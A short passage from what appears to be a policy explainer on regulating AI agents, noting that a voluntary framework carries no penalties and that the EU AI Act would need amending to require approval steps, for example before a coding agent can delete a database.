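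The drawback of this flexibility is that a company can ignore the whole framework. A hospital that let an agent adjust infusion pumps without approval would be disregarding good advice, but the framework itself contains no penalty for doing so.

The EU could put much of the same advice into its technical standards, which would give companies a legal reason to follow it. Under the present Act, however, only makers of high-risk agents would have that reason. Lawmakers would have to change the Act to require an approval step in a coding agent that can delete a database.
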